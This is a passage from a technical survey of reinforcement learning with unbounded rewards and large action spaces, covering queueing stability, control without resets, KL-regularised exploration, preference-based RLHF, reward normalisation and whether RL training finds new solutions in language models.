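**Learning without a stability guarantee.** *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) shows that Q-learning can fail without such a guarantee. Q-learning estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state without modelling the dynamics. In its basic form, it does not apply what it learns in one state to any other.

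In one of their examples, a single server has two queues and chooses which to serve. Suppose one job per minute arrives at each queue. The server completes 1.1 jobs per minute while both queues are busy, but 12 per minute when one is empty. Always serving queue 1 first is stable because queue 1 slowly empties, and the server then works through queue 2 at high speed. Always serving queue 2 first is stable for the same reason. But a server that divides its time equally lets each queue grow by 0.45 jobs per minute, so neither ever empties.

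A learner that starts with no preference behaves this way. As the queues grow, it keeps reaching states it has never visited, where it chooses actions at random with its initial probabilities. Ayesta and colleagues prove that for a range of these probabilities, the state has a positive chance of never coming back, under any update rule that learns separately in each state.

The paper also reports 1,000 simulated runs of 10,000 steps each in a load-balancing problem. The average total queue length kept growing under all four versions of Q-learning tested, while a fixed stable policy kept it level. These simulations are weaker evidence than the theorem because they used a discount factor of 0.1, which gives very little weight to future rewards. In practice, the warning signs are a total queue length that rises steadily and a share of never-visited states that doesn't fall.

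Limiting the queue to S jobs makes the state space finite, but the standard guarantees are still of little use. Weber, Bušić and Zhu (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* that the general lower bound on regret is of order √(DXAT) for X states, A actions and T rounds, where the diameter D is the time needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. According to *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023), D grows exponentially with the buffer size even for a simple queue. With only the fast server, filling an empty queue to 100 jobs takes about 245 billion rounds on average. For two actions and T = 1,000,000, √(DXAT) is then about 7 billion.

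A learner that uses the structure of the problem can do much better, because it rarely needs to know what happens in nearly unreachable states. Weber and colleagues study a system that accepts or rejects jobs of m types, with known service rates, rewards and holding costs but unknown arrival rates. Their algorithm has regret of order S·log T + √(mT·log T). With S = 100, m = 4 and T = 1,000,000, the two terms are about 1,400 and 7,400, ignoring constants. The times between arrivals are not sub-Gaussian, so the algorithm uses a truncated mean to estimate their average.

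Other recent work drops some of the usual requirements. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) compares total queue length with an empty queue rather than the best policy, so its bounds directly limit the number of waiting jobs. *Direct Sample-Average Learning for Queueing Control* (2026) never resets the queue between learning periods and can allow heavy-tailed models. It still requires certain moments to be finite and assumes the system repeatedly returns to a state from which it starts afresh.

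### Non-linear systems without resets

A robot that learns in the real world has continuous states and actions, and often nobody can reset it. In *NEORL*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) proved the first regret bound for general non-linear systems of this kind, under a Gaussian-process model of the dynamics. Their algorithm finds the policy and still-plausible dynamics model that together give the lowest average cost, then follows that policy for twice as long as the one before.

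The regret bound is of order Γ√T, where Γ is the information gain of the kernel that describes the dynamics. The original GP-UCB bound has the same form, and both are uninformative for rougher kernels.

The assumption that replaces a reward bound is again a Lyapunov condition. For every policy the learner may use, there must be an energy function V with

E[V(x′)] ≤ ρ·V(x) + K, for some ρ < 1,

and the cost must be at most a constant times 1 + V. With ρ = 0.9 and K = 1, the long-run average of V is at most 10. The dynamics must also be continuous, with Gaussian noise and a bounded kernel norm.

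Sukhija and colleagues show that if control inputs are bounded, as in most machines, and one policy satisfies the condition, then all policies do. This makes the condition easier to check, but it also excludes any system that needs active control to avoid running away, because the policy of doing nothing would have to be stable too. For example, in the system x′ = 1.2x + u with u between −1 and 1, no permitted input can bring x back on average once it exceeds 5.

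Switching too quickly between stable policies can make the state grow without bound. Suppose one policy turns the state (p, q) into (2q, 0), and another turns it into (0, 2p). Either one alone brings any state to zero within two rounds, but alternating between them turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and so on. The algorithm therefore follows each policy for a minimum time. If a switch can raise the measured energy tenfold and each policy then reduces it by 10% per round, the algorithm must wait 22 rounds to offset the increase.

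In experiments with seven simulated systems, including a pendulum, a racing car and a soft robotic arm, the learner reached the best average cost without resets. But the tested version replans at fixed intervals and looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. A later method, *SOMBRL* (2025), is easier to compute and also has sublinear regret without resets.

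Muehlebach and colleagues take a different approach that allows the learner to use unstable policies for a short time. In the simplest version, it has m candidate models, one of which is correct:

1. It scores each model by how badly it has predicted the next state so far.
2. Every M rounds, it draws a model at random, strongly favouring those with low scores.
3. It follows the policy designed for that model and adds random noise that shrinks over time.

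If the noise reveals the differences between models reliably enough, the chance of drawing a wrong model in round t is at most M²/(t − M)². For M = 2, this bound is 0.0004 at round 102. A wrong policy may make the expected future cost grow exponentially, but the learner soon stops using it. Regret is of order d_u·(log T + log m)/Δ, where Δ measures how different the models are. For models with p continuous parameters, such as neural networks, it is of order √(d_u·p·T), up to logarithmic factors.

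The early instability can cause large losses. If a wrong policy doubles the expected future cost each round and M = 2, some of the constants in the proof contain a factor of e^12, or about 160,000. If the learner knows only that the dynamics are bounded and Lipschitz, regret grows like T^0.75 for four state variables and two inputs, and its growth is closer to linear for larger systems.

The proof also requires an inequality like the equation for V in the linear example, with a small allowance for the added noise. Muehlebach and colleagues give an example that violates it, in which the next state is exp(exp(u²)) and the cost is its square. Playing u = 0 gives a cost of about 7.4 per round, but adding any Gaussian noise to u, however small, makes the expected cost infinite. Such a failure may be hard to foresee because most rounds look normal before a catastrophic one occurs.

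Regular resets make the problem easier and can greatly reduce regret. In *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025), regret grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. It still grows polynomially with episode length, because errors have more time to build up in longer episodes.

A result can cover infinite state spaces and still require bounded rewards. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Vakili and Olkhovskaya, 2024) allows infinitely many states but assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and bounded value functions. The regret is of order T^(3/4) for very smooth kernels.

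### Combining unbounded mean rewards, infinitely many actions and unknown dynamics

None of these results covers all three difficulties at once. The costs in the queueing and control results have no upper limit, but they are never negative. The rewards, which are the negated costs, are therefore at most 0, so the learner always has a finite benchmark.

| Setting | Mean rewards | Actions | Dynamics |
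|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a weighted norm | No upper limit | Can be infinite | Known |
| Heavy-tailed losses, finite tables | Bounded | Finite | Unknown |
| Queues with a Lyapunov condition | At most 0, no lower limit | Finite | Unknown |
| Linear and non-linear control | At most 0, no lower limit | Continuous | Unknown |
| Insatiable linear bandit | No upper limit | Infinite | No changing state |

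The last row is Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended environment, which has the kinds of rewards and actions this report covers but only one state.

Stability conditions are unlikely to fill the gap, because the assumption that makes learning safe also brings back an upper limit on what the learner can earn. If rewards are at most C·(1 + V) and the condition E[V(x′)] ≤ ρ·V(x) + K holds for every policy with the same constants, then no policy's long-run average reward can exceed C·(1 + K/(1 − ρ)). In the wage example, the agent does well by letting the state grow. Adler and Subramanian similarly note that when rewards increase with the state, the best policy is likely to be unstable.

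The weighted-norm condition allows growth as long as discounting outweighs it. But the condition is meant for planning, and checking it requires a bound on how fast any action can make the weight grow. A learner with unknown dynamics would have to know this bound in advance, much as a bandit learner has to know the scale of its rewards.

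## Exploring over language-model responses

Arumugam and colleagues present language models as the main application of their work. A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and they suggest that a response's usefulness may have no upper limit. In their view, the model should keep mixing untested responses with the ones users currently prefer.

The digit-guessing result is only an analogy for exploring over language-model responses. Its proofs require noiseless feedback and further gains of known size that never become harder to find, and nobody has shown that responses to a prompt meet these conditions.

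Any limit on response length also makes the set of responses finite, so each prompt has a response with the highest mean reward. Rewards can have an upper bound without anyone knowing it, which answers Arumugam and colleagues' objection that a bound would imply a known limit on human satisfaction. The practical problem is that the best response may be far better than anything the model has produced, and the learner cannot tell how much better.

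### Why bounds that count actions are useless

Theory usually treats the whole response as one action. Language models build responses from tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 50,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, there are K = 50,000^100 possible responses, or about 10^470. For T = 1,000,000, the worst-case rate √(KT) is about 10^238, which is uninformative, and UCB would never finish trying each action once.

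Useful guarantees rely on a starting model that already writes sensible responses, a penalty for moving away from that model, and a restricted class of reward functions. Trying a random subset of all token sequences would not help, because almost all of them are nonsense.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

If the starting model gives a good response with probability 1/1,000, the learner needs about 1,000 samples to find one, no matter how many responses are possible. If that probability is 10^(−9), the learner needs about a billion samples.

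Under a coverage assumption, the learner's target policy gives no response more than C times the probability that the starting model gives it. If C = 1,000, any response that the target policy gives half the time has a probability of at least 1/2,000 under the starting model.

KL regularisation makes coverage partly automatic. The learner maximises

expected reward − (1/η)·KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from the new policy π. A small η means a strong penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(η·reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^η times as likely as before.

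This also changes the benchmark. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.001, while all others have a reward of 0. With η = 5, the best regularised policy gives the good response only about 13% of the time. If its starting probability is 10^(−9), the best policy gives it less than twice in 10 million attempts. A learner can therefore have very low regret against this benchmark while almost never giving the best response.

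The benchmark, which is the highest regularised value, can be finite even when rewards are unbounded. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives this value as (1/η)·log E[exp(η·reward)], where the average is taken over the starting model's responses. The value is η/2 if the responses' mean rewards follow a standard normal distribution, but infinite for every η if they follow a Pareto distribution.

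Even with the penalty, the value of the digit-guessing problem has no upper limit. Suppose a starting model writes the first k digits correctly with probability 10^(−k), and the reward is 2^k. A policy that gives the correct 20-digit sequence 1% of the time earns an average reward of over 10,000 from those guesses, but its KL divergence from the starting model can be as low as about 0.4 nats. At the same 1% success rate, longer sequences increase the average reward much faster than the KL divergence.

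### Logarithmic regret

Zhao and colleagues prove regret of order

η·d·log(N·T)

against the best regularised policy, compared with √T in earlier work. The learner knows a list of N reward functions that includes the true one. The eluder dimension d measures how often a new response can still surprise a learner that has fitted the earlier data. For rewards that are linear in known features, it is roughly the number of features. The learner adds a bonus for uncertainty, as in UCB, and the theorem needs no separate coverage assumption. It does assume that every function on the list takes values between 0 and 1.

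The logarithm comes from the smoothness of the regularised problem. A small error e in the estimated reward changes the policy only slightly and adds about η·e² to the regret. After t rounds the squared error is about 1/t, so the total regret over T rounds grows roughly as log T.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, show that the learner may not need a bonus at all. Their learner fits a reward function by least squares and samples from the best regularised policy for that function. Its regret is of order

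η·e^(2η)·log T·log(N·T/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound contains neither the number of responses nor the eluder dimension. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that any two regularised policies give a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). Every policy the learner has used therefore provides some data about the responses that later policies favour.

This argument requires bounded rewards. The factor e^(2η) is about 7 for η = 1 and 22,000 for η = 5. If rewards range from 0 to B, it becomes e^(2ηB), so the guarantee becomes vacuous as B grows. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that regret can even stay below a constant at all horizons, but this result also requires a finite reward bound and depends on it in the same exponential way.

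With η = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the greedy guarantee is better than the one with a bonus if d exceeds about 100, ignoring constants. In a small simulation with three prompts and three responses, Wang and colleagues found that greedy sampling had lower regret than the method with a bonus under a strong or moderate penalty, but higher regret under a very weak one, which lets the greedy learner settle on a poor response.

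A regret bound that depends on the number of reward functions, N, instead of the 10^470 possible responses helps only if log N is moderate. A reward model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(16 billion) functions, so log N could be as large as 11 billion. The effective number of functions may be far smaller, but these theorems don't give a useful regret figure for such a model.

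### Learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), where r is the unknown reward.

This makes large rewards hard to measure. If response A is 10 units better than a baseline and response B is 11 units better than the same baseline, A loses to the baseline in about one comparison in 22,000 and B in about one in 60,000. Telling A and B apart by comparing each with the baseline would take tens of thousands of comparisons or more. If people compare A and B directly, they choose B 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons are usually enough.

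Earlier guarantees therefore required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the reward range R. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove this dependence with an algorithm called SE-POPO:

1. The learner compares its responses with those of a fixed model, which is the starting model at first.
2. It learns a policy that wins these comparisons nearly as often as possible, with a bonus for responses whose chance of winning is uncertain.
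3. That policy becomes the fixed model for the next stage. About R stages are enough, because each can gain at least a constant amount of reward until the fixed model is nearly as good as the best policy.

SE-POPO needs on the order of d·R⁷·log N/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best expected reward, where d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences. The theorem still assumes that all rewards lie between −R/2 and R/2, and that the best policy is not too far from the starting model in KL divergence. The factor R⁷ is also large. At R = 10 it is 10 million, while e^R is only about 22,000, and R⁷ becomes smaller than e^R only from about R = 22.

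In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for a method with a different exploration bonus and 72.4% for one without a bonus. These differences are small, so the practical benefit is much less clear than the theoretical improvement.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in preferences. But a response that already beats the baseline 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point on this measure, no matter how much more useful it becomes.

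The method in *Regularization in the Face of Uncertainty* (Chi, 2025) builds optimism into the reward estimate by looking for a reward function that both fits the comparisons and allows a high regularised value. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the true and estimated rewards are both at most some constant B in absolute value.

Comparisons show only differences in reward, so reward estimates fit the data equally well if 1,000 is added to all of them. An optimistic learner would therefore raise all its estimates without limit. Chi prevents this by requiring the average reward under a chosen policy to be zero.

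Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that bonuses of this type have no effect under a KL penalty, but their proof sets the free constant so that the bonus is always zero. With Chi's choice of constant, the bonus affects the learner by lowering the probability of responses that are common under the chosen policy. Li and colleagues propose a bonus that explicitly favours responses the starting model rarely gives, and find that it generally beats training without a bonus. In Chi's test on summaries, the optimistic model did modestly better than its non-optimistic counterpart, winning about 45% of comparisons and losing 41%.

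*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger saving in comparisons. Its learner samples 16 responses to each prompt from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and uses its uncertainty about their rewards to choose which two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the performance that a method collecting all its data from the starting model reaches with 200,000. A larger language model chose the preferred responses in place of human raters. Part of the gain comes from updating the model continually rather than from exploration. The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation to a million comparisons.

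### How training rescales rewards

The signal used to train a language model usually has an upper limit, even if the usefulness of its responses does not. Asghari and colleagues use the estimated probability that one response beats another, minus 1/2, plus a small constant. Before the constant is added, a response that wins 99% of the time gets 0.49, and no response can get more than 0.5.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the usual method for mathematics and programming. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains. The maximum reward is therefore known, and a model that already passes earns no more reward by finding a shorter proof or a faster program.

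Other tasks use graded scores, which training often normalises within a group of responses to the same prompt. *StructReward* (2026) samples eight responses, subtracts the group's average reward, divides by its standard deviation, and clips the result to between −3 and 3. The paper does this to handle prompts whose rewards may be on different scales and to keep unusually large values from dominating training.

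In a group of eight, however, a normalised reward cannot exceed √7, or about 2.65, so this cut-off has no effect. Normalisation already removes the size of an exceptional reward. If seven responses get 0, the eighth has a normalised reward of about 2.65 whether its original reward is 1 or 1,000,000. One outstanding response can also cause training to discourage a good one. If six responses get 0, one gets 10 and one gets 1,000, the normalised values are about −0.38, −0.35 and 2.65, so training discourages the response worth 10 almost as strongly as those worth 0.

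Normalising rewards within a group gives rarer successes larger values. With pass/fail rewards, a lone success in a group of eight receives a normalised reward of 2.65, while each success receives only 1 if half the group passes. *TRiMS* (2026) finds that such large values make training unstable and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. In either case, the learner must first sample a success. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success, and the other groups provide no signal.

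*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maximise the highest reward among K responses instead of the average. A response gets credit only for the amount by which it beats the best of K − 1 others. With pass/fail rewards and K = 8, a correct answer therefore gets credit only if the other seven are all wrong. This happens in less than 1% of cases when the model solves the problem half the time, and in 93% of cases when it solves the problem 1% of the time.

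In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single problem to find one excellent solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses graded rewards such as 1/runtime. Ordinary training would give a program that takes 1,900 microseconds almost the same reward as one that takes 2,000, even if the difference required a breakthrough. TTT-Discover therefore maximises log E[exp(β·reward)], which favours the highest rewards more strongly as β rises.

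The method still limits the influence of an exceptional reward. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), it chooses β for each group so that the resulting weights have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. In a group of 64 where one response has a higher reward and the rest are equal, that response gets about 31% of the weight, however large the gap in reward. A larger β can also reduce exploration of directions that score poorly at first but may later lead to better solutions, according to *CURIO* (2026).

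### Whether training finds new solutions

Researchers usually test whether training produces new solutions by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If training only makes known solutions more likely, the starting model should match the trained model's score when k is large. The test cannot prove that a solution is entirely new, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability. Even if the starting model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate could still be about 1% per attempt.

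Several results suggest that training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reports that in earlier work by Yue and colleagues, only 0–1% of problems on two mathematics tests were solved by the trained model but not by the untrained one, with up to 1,024 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is about one problem in 30, so it is weak evidence by itself.

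Yang's own study is broader. It compares 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, using eight responses per problem, and divides the gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the model answers before it reaches the limit on response length.
- **Reliability:** it is right more often when it does finish.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models exchanged.

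Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. With tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On one set of problems chosen because training had helped, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models scored 80% when the limit was about 64,000 tokens.

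*AuXSpec* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was narrowing as the number of attempts grew, but the starting model still solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the trained model solved in eight (88.2%). At the very least, training greatly reduced the number of attempts needed to find some solutions.

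The training objective also matters. On five mathematics tests, Takashiro and colleagues improved average pass@256 by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another over an earlier method that also trained for the best of K responses. These figures compare two training methods, so they do not show how many problems the starting model cannot solve.

TTT-Discover gives the clearest examples of new solutions, because it beat the best results known at the time. On one graphics processor, its program took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It also lowered the upper bound in an Erdős problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Each run generated 25,600 attempts and cost around $500.

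TTT-Discover keeps earlier solutions and often asks the model to improve one of the best. It can therefore reach a solution that the starting model would almost never write in one attempt, by taking several steps that are each more likely. This resembles finding digits in order, except that the learner doesn't know whether a further step exists or how much it would improve the solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues stop after 50 rounds of training. The user sets this limit, which is not based on an estimate of what remains to be found.
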